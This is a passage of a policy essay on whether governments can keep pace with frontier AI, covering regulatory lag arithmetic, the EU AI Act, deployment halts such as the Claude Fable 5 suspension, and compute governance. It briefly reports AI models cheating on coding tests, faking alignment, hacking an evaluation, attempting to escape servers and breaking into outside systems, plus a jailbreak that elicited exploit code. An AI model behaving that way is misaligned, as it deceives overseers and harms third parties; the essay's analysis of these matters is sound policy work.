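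In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the same idea to AI. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks that in the several years Congress can spend on an issue, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", if more computing power keeps producing more capable models. He judged that even the measures governments had begun to take were at least a year behind. Amodei is well informed but hardly neutral, since Anthropic's own releases are a large part of what he wants governments to keep up with.

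### What a lag amounts to in models and capability

Two lines of arithmetic turn a historical lag into AI terms. If *L* is the lag and *D* the doubling time, then

$$N = \frac{L}{7\ \text{weeks}}, \qquad F = 2^{L/D}$$

where *N* is the number of times a new model takes the lead on Epoch AI's capability index, at the recent median of seven weeks per leader, and *F* is the factor by which the time horizon grows. Seventeen months, the time Congress took after the Exxon Valdez spill, comes to 73 weeks and so to about ten changes of leader. With a four-month doubling time it is also 4.25 doublings, and 2 to the power 4.25 is about 19.

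The last column of the table uses a steadier measure. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index had gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that.

| Lag | Where it comes from | Changes of leading model | Growth of time horizon | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 days | September 2001 attacks to statute | 1 | 1.5× | 3 |
| 8 months | Elixir Sulfanilamide to statute | 5 | 4× | 10 |
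| 17 months | Exxon Valdez to statute | 10 | 19× | 21 |
| 3 years 5 months | Exxon Valdez to double-hull rule | 25 | 1,200× | 51 |
| About 7 years | Bhopal to workplace rule | 52 | 2 million× | 105 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach 48 hours after eight months, a little over a working week, and about 230 hours after 17 months, or nearly six working weeks. Tasks of those lengths are imaginable, but after seven years the horizon would be 25 million hours, or about 12,600 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody has a task that long or could time a human doing it, so the figure is useless as a forecast. It shows only that the trend must slow at some unknown point.

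A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months passes 16 hours in less than two months, and METR calls its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Every row of the table therefore describes models that METR's original tasks could not have measured well.

METR's fastest fit, a doubling time of 89 days, would give 56× over 17 months instead of 19×. Over seven years, the two fits differ by a factor of more than 200.

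One can check the formula against the past, at least over shorter periods. The best horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to those 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180, while the formula gives about 430. From o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, the actual factor is 18 and the formula gives 11. Over one to three years, the formula has therefore been off by a factor of about two, too high in the first case and too low in the second. That is accurate enough to tell a legislator that the technology will be very different after a 17-month lag, but not how different.

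Dividing by seven weeks is safer, because the average lead since February 2024 has been about as long as the median one. One could also count model releases instead of changes of leader. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between January and 18 November 2026, including lightweight ones, or about one a week. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days that month. Dividing 17 months by one week would make the government look slowest, with Congress more than 70 models behind.

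Epoch AI scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 141.8 on its index and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 161.0, a difference of 19.2 points. At the recent rate, scores would rise slightly more than that in seventeen months, the time Congress took to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill. If Congress moved that fast on AI, a law written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mind would end up applying to Claude Fable 5.

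Whether that would be a bad rule depends on how Congress wrote it. The sulfanilamide clause of 1938 has covered thousands of drugs that nobody had then imagined, because it required proof of safety without naming any particular chemical. A similar clause for AI would not go out of date with the next model either. But the 1938 clause only had to make companies run a simple animal test, which would have shown that the elixir was toxic. Nobody yet has a comparable test for a frontier model, and METR's difficulties measuring the time horizon suggest that existing tests quickly become inadequate.

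### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best example of what can happen to a rule while the technology advances. No disaster prompted the Act, so the times below start from its proposal and are not regulatory lags in the usual sense.

| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1 year 7 months |
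| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models | 2 years 7 months |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk uses | 6 years 7 months |
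| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

The Commission's draft regulated AI systems according to their purpose, such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the draft did not define general-purpose AI or anticipate large language models such as ChatGPT. Parliament and the member states had to add those models halfway through the negotiations, and they were still arguing over how to treat frontier models in the last weeks.

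When EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act, GPT-4 was still at the top of Epoch AI's index. Its time horizon, the length of task it could complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, was about four minutes. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, the Commission still could not fine anyone under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI for another six months.

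The Act also contains a snapshot of the sort Askland described. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In 2023, few models besides GPT-4 exceeded that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. It scores 149.7 on the index, about the same as GPT-5 at 150.0, which Epoch estimates took nearly seven times as many operations, though it admits that this estimate is speculative. The drafters foresaw some of this and let the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, but someone still has to notice the need and act each time.

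The duties for high-risk uses, the oldest part of the Act, will take effect last. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed them to the dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This was largely because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready.

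The EU started early and still had to rewrite its rule, because rapid growth can make an early rule outdated as easily as a late one. This is why Amodei did not press for strict legislation sooner. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. Amodei feared that a law written then would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, and he writes that requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. Laws are also much harder to change than a company's voluntary policy.

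Amodei connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore backed laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and incidents. He now wants binding tests, because he thinks the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview has made at least one danger definite enough to legislate against.

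It is reasonable for legislators to wait until a risk is definite, but that means deliberately starting late, and the question becomes how much time they will have left to act.

### Warnings that come too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, think there may be no warning shots. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the common hope that a limited AI disaster will alert everyone in time to prevent a worse one.

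A warning is useful to a legislature only if it precedes the disaster by more than the regulatory lag. Six weeks would be too short even at the speed of Congress in 2001, which took 69 days. Six years would be enough for most of the statutes and regulations in the historical table, but not for either of the Bhopal rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the early signs to be ambiguous as well as late. They point out that by August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models had cheated on coding problems and pretended to share their developers' aims, OpenAI's o1 had hacked its way through a test, and other models had tried to escape from their servers in laboratory settings. The world responded with "a collective shrug", since these things happened rarely, in contrived experiments, with models too weak to do damage. They expect that to continue, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence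 does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think each attempt will be only slightly more competent than the last, so none will seem like news until one succeeds.

They think people would probably misread a clear disaster too. It would almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, because in their view a superintelligent one would not leave survivors time to respond. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a pathogen, for example, AI companies could answer that the danger was bad people all along, and that everyone now needed a stronger AI to defend against the next pandemic.

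The supplement also compares AI with rockets. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable causes, including a wire with worn insulation next to a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually cannot find a comparable cause and instead retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Even a rule passed quickly would be partly guesswork if the failure it addressed were unexplained. Congress knew what it was legislating against after the elixir deaths because the FDA had identified diethylene glycol as the cause within weeks.

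Even a huge shock may change little. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Such research continued largely unfettered around the world after Covid killed millions of people, even though scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. After the September 2001 attacks, by contrast, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a disaster mostly helps people who already have a plan, which is close to what Thomas Birkland found for earthquakes and hurricanes.

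Much of this is persuasive, though it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The incidents of 2026 led companies to pause training and officials to open inquiries, but these steps fall far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The claim that the final danger gives no warning depends on their view that a dangerous superintelligence would already be beyond anyone's control when it revealed itself. Amodei expects the dangers to come in stages, first cyberattacks, then perhaps biological weapons, then AI systems acting on their own. If he is right, each stage gives some warning of the next, although he also thinks they will follow quickly. The strength of the argument about warnings depends heavily on how much time separates the stages, and nobody has good evidence on that.

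### The objection that harm follows adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that models improve quickly but argue that the government's speed should be compared with the speed of adoption instead. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes the invention of a better model from the development of products that use it, and both from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the benefits and most of the harms come when people rely on AI for something that matters, so they arrive as AI is adopted, over years or decades.

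Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the building and retrained the workers. Better generators could not have sped up these changes much.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will follow the same pattern, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there adopt new tools cautiously and often under existing regulation. They describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but then missed about two-thirds of cases. High benchmark scores do not remove this kind of problem, so hospitals, banks and airlines have good reasons to wait until it is solved.

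The adoption figures for 2026 support them. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same question in a Census Bureau survey. With a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would have quadrupled in that period, while the share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth. If adoption kept growing at that pace, it would rise from 18% to about 26% during a 17-month lag. AI use would be about one and a half times as common when the rule arrived, which legislators could surely cope with.

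McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of surveyed firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

DNA sequencing is also a precedent for rapid technical progress without an emergency. Its cost fell about 100,000-fold in the decade to 2010, halving roughly every seven months. Critics complained that the law on genetic tests and medical privacy had fallen behind, but this lag did not lead to a catastrophe, because hospitals and doctors took up the results much more slowly than the price fell.

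One can object that people adopt some AI products very quickly. According to Verfassungsblog, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Narayanan and Kapoor fairly answer that trying a chatbot, or using it to polish an email, is very different from letting it approve loans. Programming is a harder case for them. If Amodei is right that AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, one skilled profession has reorganised a good part of its work within about four years. Programming may be an exception, since programmers can test code easily and AI companies have strong reasons to use their own products.

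### Harm before adoption

The objection is weakest for harms that can reach people who have not adopted AI. A firm that has never bought an AI product can still lose its data to an attacker who uses AI. Attackers have no compliance department and can make do with unreliable tools. Amodei bases his case for urgency on this kind of harm, and says that Claude Mythos Preview showed a potential to disrupt finance and critical infrastructure.

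Anthropic's sales policy is consistent with this, since Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.2 as dangerous without waiting for a fifth of American firms to adopt it. According to TecAdmin, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic mostly limits it to organisations that pass its verification.

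Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model, such as email filters against phishing. They also say that automatic searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can run them on their own code first. Giving verified defenders early access should help in the same way. But that head start lasts only until a less careful developer catches up, and the recent median lead at the frontier is seven weeks.

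Defences also take time to adopt. Someone has to find the flaw, write the repair and install it on every machine that needs it, and installation can take a hospital or a water company months. Slow adoption helps protect patients from a bad sepsis tool, but it is dangerous when a hospital has to repair its systems faster than an attacker with a new model can find the holes. The problem may be worse in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be much greater.

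An AI system can cause harm even if nobody outside its developer adopts it. In several of the incidents that AI companies disclosed from July 2026 on, their own agents broke into outside systems during tests, with no customer involved. The damage was limited, but nobody could have predicted it from the adoption figures.

The normal-technology view is probably right about hiring, lending, medicine and most effects on jobs. Harm in these areas depends on many organisations changing how they work, the agencies that supervise them already have legal powers, and a lag of a year or two is uncomfortable but manageable. The pacing argument is stronger where a single attacker or developer could cause the harm. In those cases capability growth is a better guide to risk than adoption, provided the seven-year row of the table is not taken literally.

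The EU's postponement mostly affects rules for which delay does less harm. The duties that moved from August 2026 to December 2027 concern uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Some people will suffer from the delay, but the systems are unlikely to be transformed by then. A 16-month delay to the chapter on general-purpose models would have spanned four doublings of the time horizon.

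## The reply that deployment can be halted at once

A deployment halt is an order or decision that stops outside users from reaching an AI model, and a government can impose one without a law about AI. The long lags after past disasters were the time it took to adopt a new statute or regulation, which a halt does not require. It does require an official who already has a suitable legal power, a company to receive the order, and a service the company can switch off.

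Most frontier models are easy to switch off. Claude and ChatGPT run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and users reach them over the internet, so the developer can shut off access. In 1937 FDA inspectors spent weeks tracking down bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide in pharmacies and homes, but an AI company can withdraw a model from every customer in an evening. On this view the pacing problem is much less serious than it looks, because an order to withdraw a model works within hours, while a leading model usually stays in the lead for seven weeks.

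### Two halts before 2026

The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people off Indonesia. Nine days later the FAA told airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after, while the FAA still saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

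The FAA had the same emergency power in October as in March. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and four and a half months after the first, and the whole difference is the time officials took to conclude that the aircraft was unsafe. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020, 20 months later.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023. On 20 March a bug had shown some users other people's chat titles and payment details. On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, objecting that the company had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day and let them back on 28 April, after adding a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data, and an age check.

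The Garante acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018 and does not regulate how capable a model is. The Garante could therefore demand privacy notices, but it could not have acted against a model for being good at writing malware if the model handled personal data properly.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. The safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, blocked many cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

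At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic's older models kept running.

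*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time that a government intervention suspended general access to a model. That is right if one excludes the suspension of ChatGPT in Italy, which applied only in that country.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic did not say when Amazon made the discovery. If the researchers were using the public version, the time from discovery to halt was three days at most.

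Two weeks of intense talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 18 days under the order.

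Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before, and some users complained within days that the model had got worse.

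Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the testing;
- report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the new safeguards it builds in response;
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests;
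- work with other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these is a binding rule. The government had already been testing Anthropic's models before release for nearly two years, so the first commitment mostly extends an existing arrangement.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government's case rested on Anthropic's response as well as on the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to repair the model or withdraw it. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official.

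Semafor reported a separate worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the report had a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the worry with it.

Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It added that no model yet resists every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release in the industry.

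Two and a half weeks later Anthropic published test results to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result, but R Street quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought Amazon's team was asking what any defender would ask.

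On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about how dangerous this particular jailbreak was. The government's case is stronger when it rests on caution. Only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learn that someone has bypassed the safeguards cannot know by that evening how much further an attacker could get. That could justify turning the model off for a few days while experts check, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it off for 18 days, especially since, by Anthropic's account, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

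### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters usually check a published list to see whether a product needs a licence. An "is informed" letter adds a licence requirement for one company, starting when BIS informs it. Congress exempted most action under the 2018 act from notice-and-comment rulemaking and the usual court review of agency decisions, so the letter bound Anthropic as soon as it arrived.

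Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly, mostly to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two provisions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines both. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS can require a licence for exports that might support military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to people from every country, even those using Fable 5 for civilian purposes such as planning a holiday, and did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

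The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It seems to fit a new AI model better, but the same section requires consultation between agencies and public notice. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

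A licence requirement also applies only to exports, and it is unclear whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives one. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law treats it as an export to that person's own country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But it is unclear whether answering a user's question counts as a "release".

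In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things that Commerce might have been controlling. The easiest to defend is a control on the model's weights, or parameters. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this control would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

Commerce might instead have been controlling the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks, so an answer containing that information might count. This would justify controls on a small share of answers, but the letter required a licence for the models themselves.

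That leaves access to the running model, where the law is least favourable to Commerce. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A user of Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered such access.

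Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of this. Commerce could say that if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access amounts to release. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously recover source code from it. That is a fair comparison, but a judge might worry more about distillation, which rivals already use on a large scale.

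Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, thought the legal framework at least "facially plausible". The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter's text, calls the framework novel and uncertain. The letter probably weakened Commerce's case, because section 744.22 covers a much narrower problem than the one Lutnick was trying to solve.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It also planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce had gone beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Access came back eight days after the filing and Legion dropped the case, so the court did not settle the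 question. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes Legion's lawyer objecting that an agency could act "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Commerce has since taken a broader view of its powers over remote use, though for chips rather than models. BIS had earlier advised that export rules do not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. In November 2026 it issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips anyway, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same rule formally removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To halt another model under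 export law, officials will probably have to rely on another letter.

### OpenAI's staggered release and the voluntary review

While Fable 5 was off, the government held back an OpenAI model without issuing an order. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

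Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

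Over the next two weeks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone. Altman said OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

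Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. That may be legally correct, but it is hard to believe as a description of what happened, because OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, yet accepted it two weeks after Commerce had taken its main competitor's best models offline. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the Fable 5 order.

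The official was relying on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The steps are:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for cyber capability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
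3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. R Street reports that Trump dropped an earlier plan for 90 days after industry leaders argued that it would slow them down against China. Even 30 days is long by industry standards, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8.

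R Street argues that the Fable 5 letter imposed the same mandatory approval that the order had ruled out. The White House official also read the order as a ban on federal licensing. The order's text is narrower than either reading. It provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing scheme, and it expressly preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. R Street is still right that the two policies are hard to reconcile. Within ten days, the government promised companies a voluntary review and then used a compulsory power with no published conditions.

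### How much the speed was worth

The table below compares the four halts. The last column gives the time until general use resumed or, for Fable 5, until Commerce lifted the controls.

| Halt | Legal form | Time from trigger to halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Emergency order | 3 days from the second crash, 4½ months from the first | 20 months |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Emergency order | 11 days from the data leak | 4 weeks |
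| Claude Fable 5 | "Is informed" letter | A few hours from the letter, probably 3 days at most from the discovery | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | Before release | 13 days |

The Fable 5 order is good evidence against the claim that government always acts late. It came faster than any of the emergency acts after the nine American disasters, except those taken on the day of the event, and before anyone had publicly shown that the jailbreak had done harm. Officials can stop something quickly with little information, but they need much more to decide when it is safe to resume, and in each case the halt lasted much longer than it took to impose. An 18-day halt takes up more than a third of the roughly seven weeks that a company can expect its model to lead.

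Commerce could have shortened the halt if it had published a standard beforehand. The four House members asked Lutnick what would make him lift the order, who would decide and how long it would take. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests frontier models, but that nobody has published which results lead to which restrictions. He describes two possible standards. The first lets a government restrict a model only if it adds to what an attacker could already get elsewhere, and the second lets it restrict any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been a nearly complete defence under the first standard and irrelevant under the second, but under the second, officials should have acted against the other models too.

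Hoefer takes the broader standard seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. The standard is also easier to administer, since officials do not have to track what every other model in the world can do. But Commerce did not apply it consistently. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, although Anthropic had said on the first evening that it could do the same things. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and if Anthropic was right, the halt kept very little from attackers.

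To fill part of the gap, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure. Such a scale would help officials decide whether a jailbreak warrants a recall or only a phone call, but companies that sell the models should not be the only ones to set the scores.

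R Street objects more generally that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect, such as a shipment or a warehouse. A customer can open an account with an email address, hide their location with a virtual private network, or ask an American friend to pass on the answers. These workarounds make it hard to exclude only foreigners, but the government can still control a model, because Anthropic's servers turned out to be an effective chokepoint. Commerce wanted to keep a model from certain foreigners, and the only way to do so was to cut off access for hundreds of millions of people. The FDA was in a similar position when it had to seize a poison as a mislabelled elixir. Using a power meant for another purpose lets officials act quickly but gives them little control over the result.

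The think tank also suspects that politics played a part. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The timing does not prove a political motive, and the later pressure on OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about cyber capability in general, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received a threat of prosecution. But a government that publishes no criteria cannot easily show that it treats companies alike. Foreign customers who lost access overnight also have good reason to look for models that Washington cannot turn off.

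The speed also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Commerce could not turn the models off itself, so it relied on a letter and the threat of penalties. Anthropic turned them off within hours even though it disagreed with the order. Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Another company might have kept its model running and asked a judge that weekend to suspend the order, with some decent arguments about the meaning of "export". The length of the delay would then have depended on the court.

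## The reply that concentrated computing power shortens enforcement

Commerce could take Claude Fable 5 offline in an evening because Anthropic obeyed the letter. Another reply to the charge that government is too slow depends less on one company's goodwill. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute (the specialised chips and data-centre capacity that AI runs on), and very few companies can supply it. A government that controls those suppliers can act against developers who would ignore a letter, including foreign ones.

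The standard statement of the case comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the technical inputs of AI into data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who gets hold of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and send it abroad at almost no cost, but nobody can copy a chip that way. They list four properties that make compute a good place to intervene:

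- It is detectable. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in one data centre, which draws a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A government can keep a physical chip away from a buyer much more easily than it can keep a file away from a reader.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and add up their performance.
- Its supply is concentrated. A small number of firms dominate several of the steps in making an AI chip.

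Sastry and colleagues think these properties would help governments see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules. For example, cloud companies could report large training runs, and governments could keep an international register of chips or require several parties to consent before a risky training run starts. The 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable.

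Concentration should also save time, because a rule on AI chips has to change the behaviour of far fewer companies than an OSHA safety standard does, and most of those companies already employ lawyers who deal with export controls.

### From chip designer to developer

A chip passes through several companies before a developer can train a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a factory called a foundry manufactures it. Other firms build it into servers, which a data-centre operator installs. The developer is sometimes also the operator, as Google is, but often rents the servers.

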